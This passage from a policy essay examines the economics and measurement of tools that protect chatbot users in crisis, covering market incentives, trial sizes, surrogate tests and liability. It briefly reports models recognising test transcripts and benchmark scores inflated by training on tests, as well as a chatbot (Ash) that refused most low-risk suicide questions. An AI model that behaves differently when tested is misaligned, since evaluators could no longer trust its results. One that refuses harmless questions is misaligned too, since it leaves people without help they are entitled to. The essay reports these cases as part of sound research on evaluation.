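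In Acemoglu and Linn's model of drug research, a market that is too small attracts no research at all. The firm with the best drug for a condition earns a profit of *π* a year until a rival invents a better one. A dollar of research yields *δ* new drugs on average, and the interest rate is *r*. If new drugs arrive at a rate of *n* a year, owning the best one is worth *π*/(*r* + *n*), because both interest and the risk of losing the lead reduce the value of future profits. Firms add research until a dollar spent on it returns exactly a dollar, so *δπ*/(*r* + *n*) = 1, which gives *n* = *δπ* − *r*. If the market is so small that *δπ* is less than *r*, nobody does any research.

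The comparison with drugs is imperfect. A drug maker's sales grow with the number of patients, whereas ten times as many injured chatbot users would not help a tool maker unless the harm became more expensive for AI companies. But a classifier is also far cheaper to develop than a drug, for which Dubois and colleagues cite costs of $800 million to $1 billion, so a market too small to support a drug might easily support a classifier.

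A larger market may not produce the underlying science, either. Medicare Part D, a US government programme that began subsidising older people's prescriptions in 2006, enlarged the market for the drugs they use. Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins, in *Market Size and Research Evidence from the Pharmaceutical Industry*, found no effect on biomedical research in the following decade. If nobody yet understands how a conversation turns a false belief into a delusion, more customers for classifiers might not change that, and research grants would be a better remedy.

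### Copying and the seat belt

Appropriability is the share of an invention's value that its inventor can capture as income. The three-point seat belt, which Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin designed in the late 1950s, shows how small that share can be. Volvo Group's *The three points that saved one million lives* credits the belt with saving at least a million people. At an assumed value of $1 million a life, the benefit would be $1 trillion. Volvo let every other car maker use the patent for free. Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo* says it did so immediately, while Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* dates the decision to around 1963.

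Volvo still gained from its seat belt because it sold cars. Arbel (2026) argues in *Catalytic Regulation* that the company saw earlier than its rivals that customers cared about safety, and that the gamble made it one of the best-known car brands in the world. Customers' interest in safety was far from obvious at the time. Ford had offered seat belts for an extra $9 in 1956 and gained no advantage over Chevrolet, and Volvo's own customers resisted the new belt at first.

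Anyone could copy the seat belt only because Volvo, which held a patent on it, chose not to charge for it. A firm that made only seat belts could not have afforded to give up that income, and a firm that makes only safety tools is in the same position.

Tool makers also have weaker protection against copying than a patent gives the inventor of a mechanical device. Anyone can try a published training method, and a published test set is free to use. An AI company that rents a classifier could run it on its users' conversations and train a substitute on the results. A contract can forbid this, but the tool maker may never find out about a breach. The tool maker could run the classifier only on its own computers, but then the AI company would have to send users' private messages to the tool maker.

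A firm can profit from an invention even if it captures little of the benefit, as long as the part it captures exceeds the cost of development. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* reports the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators in American business captured only about 2.2% of the total benefit of their innovations after the Second World War, yet plenty of innovation happened. The tool maker in the example above captures a much larger share, $2 million for every $20 million of harm it prevents, but with four buyers it still can't cover its costs.

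Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that each company may underinvest in safety because it can benefit from what others spend. A public good is one that nobody can be kept from using and that one person's use does not diminish. That description fits the knowledge behind a safety tool better than the protection the tool provides. If OpenAI installs a better classifier, it protects ChatGPT's users but not Claude's, though Anthropic may learn from the method.

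If copying is the main obstacle, a period of exclusivity would help the tool maker but leave users of other products without the tool. Arbel suggests a compromise in which patent holders must license safety inventions to everyone at modest royalties. Governments or charities could instead pay for the tool once and then give it away.

### A handful of powerful buyers

A tool maker's bargaining position gets worse once its tool works, because it has already spent the $12 million and any payment is better than none. If all six buyers offer $1 million a year instead of $2 million, the tool maker earns $18 million and may well accept. But an investor who foresees this will calculate an expected revenue of $6 million and refuse to fund the work.

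The Center for Global Development (CGD), a think tank, says markets commonly undersupply innovation when a few large buyers can push prices too low to repay the cost of invention. In its example, COVID-19 vaccines, the capacity to make three billion courses a year was worth an estimated $5,800 per course to the world, but buyers paid $6 to $40. Those buyers were mostly governments, which also faced political pressure to keep prices low. AI companies have a different source of bargaining power, since they can often do the work themselves. A company that could reproduce a working classifier for $3 million would have no reason to pay $6 million to use someone else's for three years.

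A small firm can still sell to these buyers. ThroughLine matches users in crisis with helplines from its network of 1,600. Blackbird, a venture capital firm, lists it as a seed-stage company with 11 to 50 employees. Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all hired ThroughLine, and that its founder, Elliot Taylor, runs it from his home in rural New Zealand.

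ThroughLine's service has features that a classifier lacks. A copy of its helpline list soon goes out of date unless someone keeps checking that each line still answers, and one firm can do that checking for every AI company more cheaply than each could alone. The AI company still detects the crisis, and ThroughLine begins work only after the company's system sends it a user.

A buyer can also purchase the whole firm. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* describes one such deal. Promptfoo's platform tests AI models against simulated attacks. The company had raised more than $23 million and was reportedly valued at $86 million in 2025. The prospect of such a sale may encourage investors to back tool makers, but the sale itself can leave rival AI companies with a once-independent supplier that now belongs to a competitor.

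Smaller AI companies, such as those that run companion apps, are less able to build their own tools, but many have little money to buy them from others, and some would lose little if sued. Where buyers have the power to force prices down, the most useful remedy is a binding price agreed before development starts. A tax credit lowers the tool maker's costs but doesn't stop customers from demanding a lower price once the tool is built.

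### Conversations that outsiders cannot see

To learn the early signs of a crisis, a tool maker needs conversations from people who later came to harm, and many more from people who did not. AI companies have both, but Moore and colleagues obtained logs from only 19 people.

Even an organisation that helps the same users sees only its own part of the case. eMHIC's *Localized Crisis Helplines Integrated into ChatGPT and Sora* explains that crisis counsellors can't access OpenAI accounts and that OpenAI doesn't monitor what users tell the counsellors. This protects people's privacy, but it also means the counsellor can't see what led to the referral and OpenAI can't see whether it helped.

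Outsiders try to make up for this with simulation. mpathic, a start-up that employs clinicians to test and improve AI models, writes synthetic conversations for situations that rarely occur. GeekWire quotes a comparison with self-driving cars, whose developers can simulate a child running into the road thousands of times without waiting for it to happen. mpathic says its programme cut a model's undesired or dangerous responses by more than 70% in one early project.

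Simulation works well when experts already know what to look for. A simulated user shows only the signs its designers wrote into it, so it can't reveal a warning sign that clinicians have not yet noticed. A simulated user also can't come to harm, so the tool maker never observes the outcome it is trying to predict.

Academic researchers face the same obstacle, and few have worked on these problems. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers that leading AI conferences published in 2025. More than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only ten dealt with threats to users' thinking or mental health. That figure probably undercounts work on rare harms, because a keyword search may miss relevant papers and *Brainrot* is chiefly about addiction and the loss of skills. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several explanations, including commercial incentives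 and industry's influence on academic research. They also point out that mental health problems are hard to identify early and may become visible only over one or more whole conversations, while a single message is often enough to identify hate speech. They say that these explanations rest heavily on their own perception.

AI companies have good reasons to refuse outside firms access to user conversations, so more money would not solve this problem. People who write to chatbots about suicide expect that strangers will not read their messages. A tool maker could send its classifier to the AI company, which would run it on stored conversations and return only the scores, but this still requires the company's cooperation. If access is the main obstacle, a legal duty to give approved outsiders a secure way to test their tools may do more than a subsidy.

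### Who pays for safety tools now

These obstacles should make outside tool makers scarce and poorly funded, but the evidence is mixed. In May 2026 the charity Common Sense Media (2026) launched the Youth AI Safety Institute, which tests AI products that children use and publishes the results, as crash-test organisations do for cars. It also builds open-source tests that developers can run on their own models. CNN reports that the institute has a starting budget of $20 million a year. Its funders include Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest, but according to the charity they have no say in the research.

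AI companies have also jointly funded free tools. Bloomberg Government's *Roblox Joins Tech Companies in New Fund to Protect Kids Online* (2025) reports that Alphabet, OpenAI, Roblox and Discord launched the ROOST project with more than $27 million. According to McKay's *Google, OpenAI, Roblox, and Discord Form Child Safety Group*, the money covers its first four years, or about $7 million a year. ROOST mainly helps platforms find and report images of child sexual abuse. The law already puts pressure on companies to address that problem, which is different from a chatbot mishandling a crisis. Still, ROOST shows that rivals will sometimes share the cost of a tool that none of them needs to own.

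Private investors have also put money into this area. mpathic raised $15 million in 2025 and says its move into AI safety made it grow fivefold in one quarter.

Security tools for business customers attract much larger sums. Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* lists what established technology companies paid for start-ups that protect AI systems from attack or control how employees use them. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI for $650 million, and Check Point bought Lakera for about $300 million. Eight of the deals total roughly $2.5 billion, although several prices are estimates.

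Businesses are better customers because they bear much of the loss themselves when an AI system leaks their data or misleads their clients. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) describes uncertainty about such risks as a major barrier to large companies adopting AI. A tool that reduces this uncertainty therefore also helps to sell AI. Businesses also far outnumber AI companies. Six hundred businesses that each pay $20,000 a year bring in the same $12 million as the six AI companies in the example, but losing two of the businesses would barely reduce the tool maker's revenue.

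The gap is smaller than these totals make it look, because a company's price reflects all the profits its buyer expects, while a charity's budget covers one year's spending. mpathic raised $15 million in a single year, which is not far below the $23 million Promptfoo had raised in total. One start-up can't show that the whole field is healthy, but it does show that investors will consider funding companies in it.

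Paladin Capital Group's *Safety Tech Market Value Exceeded $1 Billion in 2025* puts investment in the broader "safety tech" sector at $1.1 billion in 2025, up from $792 million the year before. The largest category combines AI safety, security and assurance, so the total may include very little for users in crisis. Paladin also invests in the sector, so it has an interest in describing it as growing.

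AI companies do not publish most of their internal spending, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. A small outside market could mean that nobody is doing the work, or that OpenAI and its rivals are doing most of it themselves. Their public promises are not a reliable guide to what they spend. Arbel notes that OpenAI committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to a safety team and then gave it only 1% to 2%. That team worked on controlling much more powerful future systems, so the figure does not show how much OpenAI spends on protecting users in crisis.

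### Invention or adoption

The main objection to subsidising tool makers is that existing methods could have prevented many incidents. OpenAI, for example, did not need a new invention to start looking for signs of psychological distress among its users. If companies don't use the good tools that already exist, paying outsiders to invent more won't protect anyone.

The wide gap between current products in Transluce's tests supports this view. If the worst of the newest models matched the best, it would reinforce delusions or mania in about 94% fewer cases. At least one company already knows how to reduce this harm, but its rivals may not. As Arbel points out, a company that gains customers by being safer has a reason to keep its methods to itself.

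Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026) reports that the same tests, which simulated more than 50,000 conversations, also found most models too willing to help with farewell notes or fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent. Fortune (2026) describes similar results from mpathic, which tested six major models and found that they struggled with indirect signs of suicide risk and with small clues that a belief was becoming more distorted. mpathic sells help with these problems, so it has an interest in finding them, but Transluce, a nonprofit, reached a similar conclusion. The tools for measuring such failures are also immature. Jonathan Zittrain, faculty director of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, said that evaluation methods "are still catching up to the technology itself" in the center's announcement of a research programme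 on AI and young people (Berkman Klein Center, 2026).

Both diagnoses are therefore partly right, but for different failures. When one product handles a situation well and another handles it badly, the problem is mostly adoption, which liability, legal duties and customers' purchasing requirements address directly. When every product fails, as with hidden distress, someone has to invent a solution, so grants, tax credits or pull funding make more sense. A funder unsure which problem it faces could pay a tool maker only after AI companies have installed its tool.

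Any car maker could use Bohlin's seat belt design for free by 1963, but US law did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968. In 1967, Bohlin presented Volvo's analysis of 28,000 accidents, which helped inspire the rule, according to Lemelson-MIT.

Rules that require or pay for adoption can also encourage invention, because they create customers. Filson and colleagues discuss research by the economist Amy Finkelstein on vaccines. In 1991 US health authorities recommended that all infants receive the hepatitis B vaccine, and the number of new clinical trials rose from 1.25 a year in the mid-1980s to 3.25 a year in the late 1990s. For flu vaccines, which Medicare began to cover in full in 1993, the number rose from none to three. A duty to protect chatbot users could have a similar effect if it rewarded better results, but a duty only to display a helpline number would give an AI company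 no reason to buy a better classifier.

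## How to tell whether a tool reduces a rare harm

Paying for better results works only if the payer can tell whether results have improved, which is hard when the harm is rare. Most of the people a detector flags are not in danger, and a trial has to follow millions of users to detect a difference in injuries. Companies therefore measure something easier, such as a test score, which can rise even if no one is safer.

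### Why most alarms are false

The detector in the earlier example catches 90% of users with suicidal intent and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It flags roughly 11,300 people in every million users, and only 12% of them have suicidal intent. For a condition that affects one user in 100,000, an equally accurate detector would find nine real cases among roughly 10,000 flags per million users.

False alarms bother users and also make the number of flags a poor measure of harm. Suppose a safety tool halves the number of real cases from 1,500 to 750. The total number of flags falls by only 6%, from about 11,300 to 10,700. If the company instead adjusts the detector so that it wrongly flags 0.5% of users rather than 1%, flags fall by 44%, but the number of real cases stays at 1,500. A payer that rewarded fewer flags would mostly be paying for changes to the detector.

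Human reviewers can correct the count by reading the flagged conversations. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) did this for Ash, a chatbot designed for mental health support. In a random sample of 600 conversations, clinicians found six that involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm. An AI judge had flagged all six, along with five harmless ones. It classified about 99% of the harmless conversations correctly, but only six of its 11 flags were correct. At a prevalence of 0.15% instead of 1%, about 15% of the flags from an equally accurate judge would be correct.

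Reading the flagged conversations does not reveal the cases the detector missed. Finding six out of six cases is statistically compatible with a true detection rate as low as 54%. Some cases are also very hard to spot. One Ash user had invented a code of shapes and colours for urges to self-harm, and Ash's safety classifier did not flag later messages that used only the code.

### How many users a trial needs

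If a failure occurs in a share *r* of conversations, the chance of seeing none in *n* conversations is (1 − *r*)^*n*, or roughly exp(−*rn*). That chance drops to 5% when *rn* is about 3. A tester who sees no failures in *n* conversations can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that the rate is below one in 100,000, the tester needs about 300,000 conversations with no failures.

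Stamatis and colleagues checked 600 conversations for cases where Ash failed to offer crisis resources in a risky conversation. They found none and report an upper limit of 0.5% on the failure rate. But only six of the conversations were risky, so the other 594 couldn't have contained a failure. Ash offered crisis resources in all six, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 39% in risky conversations. Their larger audit, of 20,000 conversations, is more informative. Clinicians confirmed 80 risky conversations that the safety classifier had missed, and Ash didn't offer crisis resources in three of them. Most of the researchers work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash.

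Showing that a tool prevents injuries requires two groups of users, one with the tool and one without. Let *p*₁ be the share injured without the tool and *p*₂ the share injured with it. For rare events, the number of users needed in each group is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁ + *p*₂) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits to 5% the chance of finding a difference when there is none. The 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, which is the usual standard. If the tool cuts yearly injuries from one in 100,000 users to one in 200,000, then *n* = 7.84 × 0.000015 / 0.000005², or about 4.7 million users in each group. There would be about 47 injuries in the group without the tool and 24 in the group with it.

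A less effective tool needs a much larger trial. If it prevented only a fifth of the injuries, each group would need about 35 million users. Underreporting also increases the number of users needed. If only a third of injuries were reported, the original trial would need 14 million users in each group.

A company with a billion users could run the version that needs 4.7 million users on less than 1% of them. A companion app with 100,000 users has too few to run it, and a tool maker would need a very large partner.

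Counting bad replies instead of injuries makes the trial smaller, and nobody has to follow users' health. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used an AI model to grade real ChatGPT conversations. They found 5.6 unacceptable replies about self-harm per 100,000 for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 3.7 for GPT-5.4 (March 2026). By the same formula, a trial would need about two million replies from each model to detect a fall of that size reliably, but their sample for GPT-5.4 had about 700,000.

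Researchers can partly get round this problem when they measure unsafe replies. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that alters a model's internal activity so that it produces unsafe replies more often, then uses statistical weights to estimate how often the unaltered model would produce them. The method needs 5% of the samples that ordinary repeated testing does. It can't be used to measure injuries, because researchers may not cause more injuries in order to count them.

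### How OpenAI tested its October 2025 update

A measure that stands in for the harm itself is called a surrogate measure. OpenAI used three of them to test the ChatGPT update of October 2025:

- An AI model graded replies to more than 1,000 difficult conversations on each topic.
- Psychiatrists and psychologists rated more than 1,800 replies.
- OpenAI estimated how often replies in recent live conversations fell short of its written guides.

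| Topic | Acceptable replies on hard tests, August and October models | Fall in undesired replies, clinicians' ratings (compared with GPT-4o) | Fall in inadequate replies, live traffic (compared with August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% → 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 42% | about 80% |

All three measures show an improvement, so the replies probably did get better, but the size of the improvement is less clear. Inadequate replies about psychosis, mania and delusions fell by 89% on the hard tests and by 65% in live traffic. The clinicians' figures are smaller still, but they compare the update with GPT-4o, an older model.

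One reason to distrust the hard tests is that OpenAI built them around conversations that its existing models had handled badly (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, 2025). A chatbot's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so if a tester picks a conversation because the reply was bad, even the same model will often do better on a second try. OpenAI also used the same guides to train the model and to score it, so a flaw in the guides would affect both.

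The clinicians' ratings are more independent, but the clinicians agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. If half of all replies were acceptable, two raters guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so 74% would be only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A tool maker whose payment depended on such ratings could reasonably dispute a narrow result.

More detailed scoring rules help raters agree. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, tested VERA-MH, a free test set in which AI models play users at various levels of suicide risk. Clinicians rated 90 of the resulting conversations with a 30-item form. Their agreement was 0.77 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and an AI judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81. The clinicians all worked for one company, Spring Health, and had trained together, so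 clinicians without that shared background might agree less. The Spring Health clinicians gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism.

### Whether the tests predict live results

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI compared the results of the company's hard tests with what happened after several models were released. They looked at 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of bad reply in live use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The hard tests correctly predicted the direction of the change in seven of them, about as many as a coin toss would.

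An alternative they call deployment simulation was right in 12 of the 13. It takes real conversations with the previous model, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. Because the conversations are a random sample of ordinary use, the share of bad replies is also a forecast of the share after release.

Deployment simulation can still miss large changes. It forecast that GPT-5.4 would encourage unhealthy emotional reliance in 10.6 replies per 100,000, slightly below GPT-5.2's live rate of 12.6, but GPT-5.4's live rate was 32.1. The hard tests gave no clear warning either, since OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 generally performed on par with GPT-5.2. Across all 20 kinds of bad behaviour, the simulation was no more accurate on average than assuming that nothing would change.

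Rarity limits this method too. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages.

### DelusionEval

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) is the most realistic public test for delusions. It uses 589 excerpts, each up to 20 messages long, from the real chats of 18 people who reported psychological harm. The earlier study of delusional spirals used the same chats.

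The test works as follows:

1. At each point where the user wrote something, the model under test receives the real conversation so far and writes its own reply.
2. An AI judge scores the reply from 0 to 10 for a particular behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion, claiming romantic feelings or discouraging self-harm. There are 16 behaviours in all.
3. A cutoff for each behaviour turns the score into a yes or a no. In an earlier check, these verdicts matched those of human raters 78% of the time.
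4. The test discards the reply and continues from the original conversation, so every model faces the same messages.

In the original chats, the chatbot showed delusional behaviour in 86% of the scored replies. Every model the researchers tested did better, with rates from about 11% to 70%. Newer and larger models were not consistently better. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 showed more romantic or similarly personal behaviour than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 (27% compared with 14%).

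When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30% to 41%. A test that uses only short conversations would therefore miss some of these failures.

DelusionEval also shows how much the choice of conversations can make a model appear to improve. Most of the original replies came from GPT-4o. When the researchers ran GPT-4o again on the same excerpts, its rate of delusional behaviour fell to 50%, although nobody had improved the model. They expected some fall because they had chosen harmful excerpts. The test also leaves out ChatGPT's memory and standing instructions, which may explain part of the fall. A payer that used the original chats as its baseline would have credited a tool with a large improvement even if the tool had done nothing.

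The test has other limits. Eighteen people can't represent everyone at risk, and the user in the transcript never reacts to the new reply. The scores also don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use. Moore and colleagues warn that a good result doesn't prove that a model is clinically safe.

### How a good score can mislead

Developers can train a model on the test itself, or on cases so similar that the model learns little beyond how to pass. Popular tests also become too easy. Stamatis and colleagues ran several models on SimpleSafetyTests, a set of plainly dangerous requests, and nearly all the replies were appropriate. On a different set of prompts about suicide and self-harm, GPT-5.1 gave harmful replies 44% of the time. A company that chose its own test could report either result.

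Scores may also rise because models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (2024) found that scores on about half of AI safety benchmarks closely track general ability and computing power. A reward tied to such a benchmark would pay companies for releasing their next model, which they would have done anyway. The problem seems smaller for delusions, since DelusionEval scores did not reliably improve with model size or release date. A payer can reduce the problem by comparing the same model with and without the tool.

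A third problem is that an evasive reply can count as a success. In DelusionEval, the small model Qwen3.5-9B showed delusional behaviour in about 13% of replies, slightly less than GPT-5.4's 16%. A payer that looked only at delusions would have ranked Qwen3.5-9B first, even though it discouraged self-harm or violence in only 5% of the relevant replies, compared with 63% for GPT-5.4.

A tool can look safe because it is too cautious. In one test, Stamatis and colleagues measured how often models directly answered questions related to suicide. Ash rarely did. It directly answered only 5% of the questions that clinicians had rated as very low risk, while GPT-5 answered all of them. GPT-5 might be more useful to someone with a harmless question, such as a student or a worried friend.

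The best defence is to score whether the user got help. VERA-MH scores whether the chatbot noticed the risk, asked about it directly and guided the user to human care, and it rates failing to offer crisis resources as potentially harmful. Anthropic separately measures how often Claude refuses harmless requests on these topics, and found a rate below 0.1% for the models it tested.

Even a referral is only a proxy for safety. In one of the three conversations counted as failures for Ash, the chatbot calmed the user without mentioning a helpline, and the user later wrote that the urge to self-harm had gone away.

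### What happened when drug regulators accepted surrogates

Medicine has long dealt with this problem. Since 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration has granted "accelerated approval" to drugs for serious conditions based on surrogate measures, such as whether a tumour shrinks. The manufacturer must then run a further trial to confirm that patients benefit.

In a study of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2013 and 2017, only 43% were shown to improve survival or quality of life within five years, according to The ASCO Post, a cancer newspaper. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) reports that 22% of the 46 approvals in the study ended in withdrawal, and 15% still had unfinished trials after a median of 6.3 years.

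Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, estimated that about 179,000 older Americans on Medicare received new cancer drugs early, which cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion. About 45% of these patients got a drug that was shown to prolong life, and 17% got one that the manufacturer later withdrew for that use.

It also gained patients about 76,000 years of life, so refusing to act on surrogates would have harmed patients too. But three approvals accounted for 68% of that gain. The manufacturers of the other drugs still received full payment while the evidence was incomplete, so they had little reason to complete it quickly.

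How long a tool takes to prove itself can indicate how well it works. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 accelerated approvals that later became regular ones, and found that the most beneficial drugs tended to complete their trials soonest. A payer for safety tools could therefore set a deadline and stop paying for any tool still unproven by then.

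The surrogates for AI harms are probably weaker than those for cancer drugs, because no large trial has yet linked a chatbot's test score to injuries among its users. But an AI company can randomly assign a safeguard to millions of users for very little money, which no drug maker can do.

### What a payer could demand

#### Hidden test cases

The AI company and the tool maker can't train on a test that neither has seen. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar precaution for tests of resistance to manipulation, where half of the hostile prompts came from an AI attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. A payer should also test the whole product. OpenAI runs its hard tests without the safeguards around the model, so those tests wouldn't detect any benefit from an outside classifier.

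Hidden test cases soon stop being secret if the tester sends them to a company's servers, so the payer needs a steady supply of new ones. Models may also recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from a test, it classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from six conventional kinds of test as tests, compared with 5.4% of transcripts from real use. None of the six dealt with mental health, but the result is a reason to base test cases on real conversations.

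Using real conversations puts privacy at risk, because they contain some of the most personal things people write. DelusionEval used software to remove names and other identifying details, and eight researchers then checked the excerpts by hand. It kept the excerpts short, partly because longer ones could not be anonymised reliably. But the models behaved worst in longer conversations. A payer could use invented conversations instead, but these would be less realistic.

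#### Staged rollouts with a comparison group

The company gives the tool to a randomly chosen group of users first and compares them with users who don't have it yet. Comparing results before and after a release is much less reliable. Williams and colleagues found that rates of bad behaviour often varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next, although changes to ChatGPT's instructions may explain some of that variation.

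A small rollout gives little evidence of whether a tool reduces a rare harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) says that early comparisons on live users had "wide error bars". The live comparison suggested that GPT-5.1 Instant's replies on mental health were slightly better than the previous model's, but its score on the hard test fell from 94% to 88%. The payer should therefore set the size of the groups and the measure of success before the rollout begins.

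Larger trials intrude on more people's privacy. If the detector described earlier scanned all 9.4 million users in the large trial for one week, it would wrongly flag about 94,000 people, and reviewers might then read their conversations. Measuring injuries would intrude even more, since the researchers would have to survey users about their health or link their accounts to medical records. The trial also raises an ethical problem, because half of the users go without a tool that may protect them. A staged rollout reduces this problem by eventually giving everyone the tool.

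#### Independent access to data

A payer has little reason to trust results that only the company being paid can check. But outside evaluators, like tool makers, generally can't see real conversations, as OpenAI acknowledges.

Public data can partly fill the gap. WildChat is a collection of chats whose users agreed to their release in exchange for free access to ChatGPT. When Williams and colleagues ran their simulation on 100,000 of these chats from 2023 and 2024, 64% of their predictions about which of two models would do better were correct. Their forecasts of the rates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That accuracy may be good enough to expose a tool that does nothing, but not to set a payment that depends on the exact improvement.

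An auditor could instead work inside the company's systems and take away only totals, though a few more strangers would have to read some users' messages to check the automatic grader. An audit that respects users' privacy choices could also miss the users who matter most. OpenAI's study, for example, left out all temporary chats and anyone who had not allowed the company to use their data to improve its models, and people in crisis may be especially likely to make those choices.

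#### Payment after the outcome is known

The payer can hold back part of the money until a large trial shows fewer injuries, or at least fewer bad replies in live use. This avoids the main mistake of accelerated approval, but waiting is expensive for a small tool maker. At 10% interest, $1 million due in three years is worth about $750,000 today. The payer could reduce this burden by paying part of the reward after the tool passes a hidden test and the rest after the rollout.

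AI products also change faster than injuries can be counted. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 in about seven months, so a three-year study of a tool might end long after the company had replaced the model the tool was built for. Bad replies in live use are a more practical basis for most payments, and injury counts can serve as a slower check on whether fewer bad replies mean fewer people hurt.

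Long studies also require someone to keep sensitive records for years. OpenAI lets ChatGPT carry short safety summaries from one conversation to another, but keeps them only for a limited time. To find out whether a person who wrote about suicide in March had been hospitalized by December, researchers would need to keep a record linking that person to the conversation. They could ask volunteers for permission, but the sample would be smaller and less representative.

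## Liability, legal duties and insurance as sources of demand

Governments can make AI companies want protection without paying anyone to invent it. In the earlier example, a tool that prevents $20 million of harm a year is worth only $2 million a year to a company that pays for a tenth of the harm. If the company paid for half, the same tool would be worth $10 million. Courts can raise the share that companies pay, legislatures can require protection outright, and insurers can charge careless companies more.

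### What an injured user must prove

A plaintiff who sues for negligence must prove that the company owed the user a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, and that this caused a real injury. Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to prove that the company was careless, but must still prove that the product caused the injury and, in American product cases, that it was defective.

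When the alleged defect is in the design, the two rules differ less than they seem to, because courts often expect the plaintiff to show that a safer design was feasible, which is close to proving carelessness. Transluce's tests could serve as evidence, since a rival model that rarely reinforces delusions shows that a safer design is feasible.

Companies can also argue that a chatbot's words are not a product. A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would settle that for companion chatbots by making harmful output from negligent or defective design "actionable as a product defect claim". It would also remove the defence under Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. But a state can't override a federal law, so courts might not enforce that clause.

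Trout explains that under ideal conditions, economists can prove that various liability rules all lead companies to take the right amount of care. The rules lead to different levels of care once companies escape paying for some of the harm. In the earlier model, the best level of spending for society was $64 million. If a court treats that as reasonable care, a company that spends $64 million owes nothing, while one that spends less owes its usual share of all the remaining harm.

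| Share of the harm the company pays | Spending under strict liability | Spending under negligence |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $64m | $64m |
| 50% | $51m | $64m |
| 25% | $37m | $37m |
| 10% | $18m | $18m |

At 50%, a company that ignored the standard would do best to spend $51 million and would expect to pay out another $20 million, so meeting the standard is cheaper. At 25%, ignoring the standard is cheaper, at $57 million in total, so the company ignores it. The company switches to meeting the standard once the share rises above 1/*e*, or about 37%.

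Negligence can therefore produce more care than strict liability, but only if the court knows what reasonable care is. Hardly anyone yet knows what it is for a crisis classifier. Strict liability leaves the company, which has the data, to work out how much care to take. It also gives the company a reason to limit risky use, such as conversations that run through the night. Under negligence, a company that meets the standard owes nothing for the injuries that still happen, however many hours people spend on its product.

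Causation is an obstacle under both rules. Suppose 100 people in some group would have had a breakdown anyway, and a chatbot raises the number to 130. For any one of the 130, the chance that the chatbot was responsible is 23%. American civil courts generally require plaintiffs to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the injury. On these statistics alone, all 130 plaintiffs would lose, and the company would pay nothing for the 30 injuries it caused. A particular plaintiff may have a much stronger case because of evidence in chat logs. Courts could also award each plaintiff 23% of their losses, which would make the company pay for about as much harm as it caused.

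### Making rivals pay the shortfall

Even a plaintiff who wins may collect little from a company with few assets. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that when a leading AI company causes a catastrophe and can't pay all the damages, the others should cover the rest. American states have a similar arrangement for insurance, in which the surviving insurers pay the claims of one that fails. Each company's share would depend on how risky it is, which Friedman suggests estimating from its computing power, the size of its models and its AI revenue.

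Friedman is writing about pandemic-scale disasters, but the idea could extend to injured users. Suppose the maker of a companion app owes injured users $70 million but has only $20 million. Its rivals would owe the remaining $50 million, and a rival with 40% of the industry's measured risk would pay $20 million. If a better classifier would have halved the shortfall, the rivals would together have saved $25 million by giving the company one. At present they gain nothing when someone else's product becomes safer. Friedman expects companies in this position to share safety tools, agree on common practices and audits, and perhaps set up a mutual insurer, as large American law firms have done.

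A company might take less care if its rivals will pay for the harm it causes. Friedman's main answer is that rivals should pay only after the responsible company has run out of money. If bankruptcy would do more harm than good, the rivals' money could instead be a loan that the company must repay.

The formula for dividing damages is a bigger problem for rare harms. It uses computing power and revenue, which measure a company's size rather than how well its chatbot handles a suicidal user. A large company that installed an excellent classifier would still owe the same share, so it would have more reason to police small rivals than to improve its own product. It might, for example, refuse to let companion apps use its models. The scheme also doesn't address causation. Friedman acknowledges that if courts rarely find companies liable, companies have little reason to fear a share of anyone else's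 damages.

### California's chatbot laws

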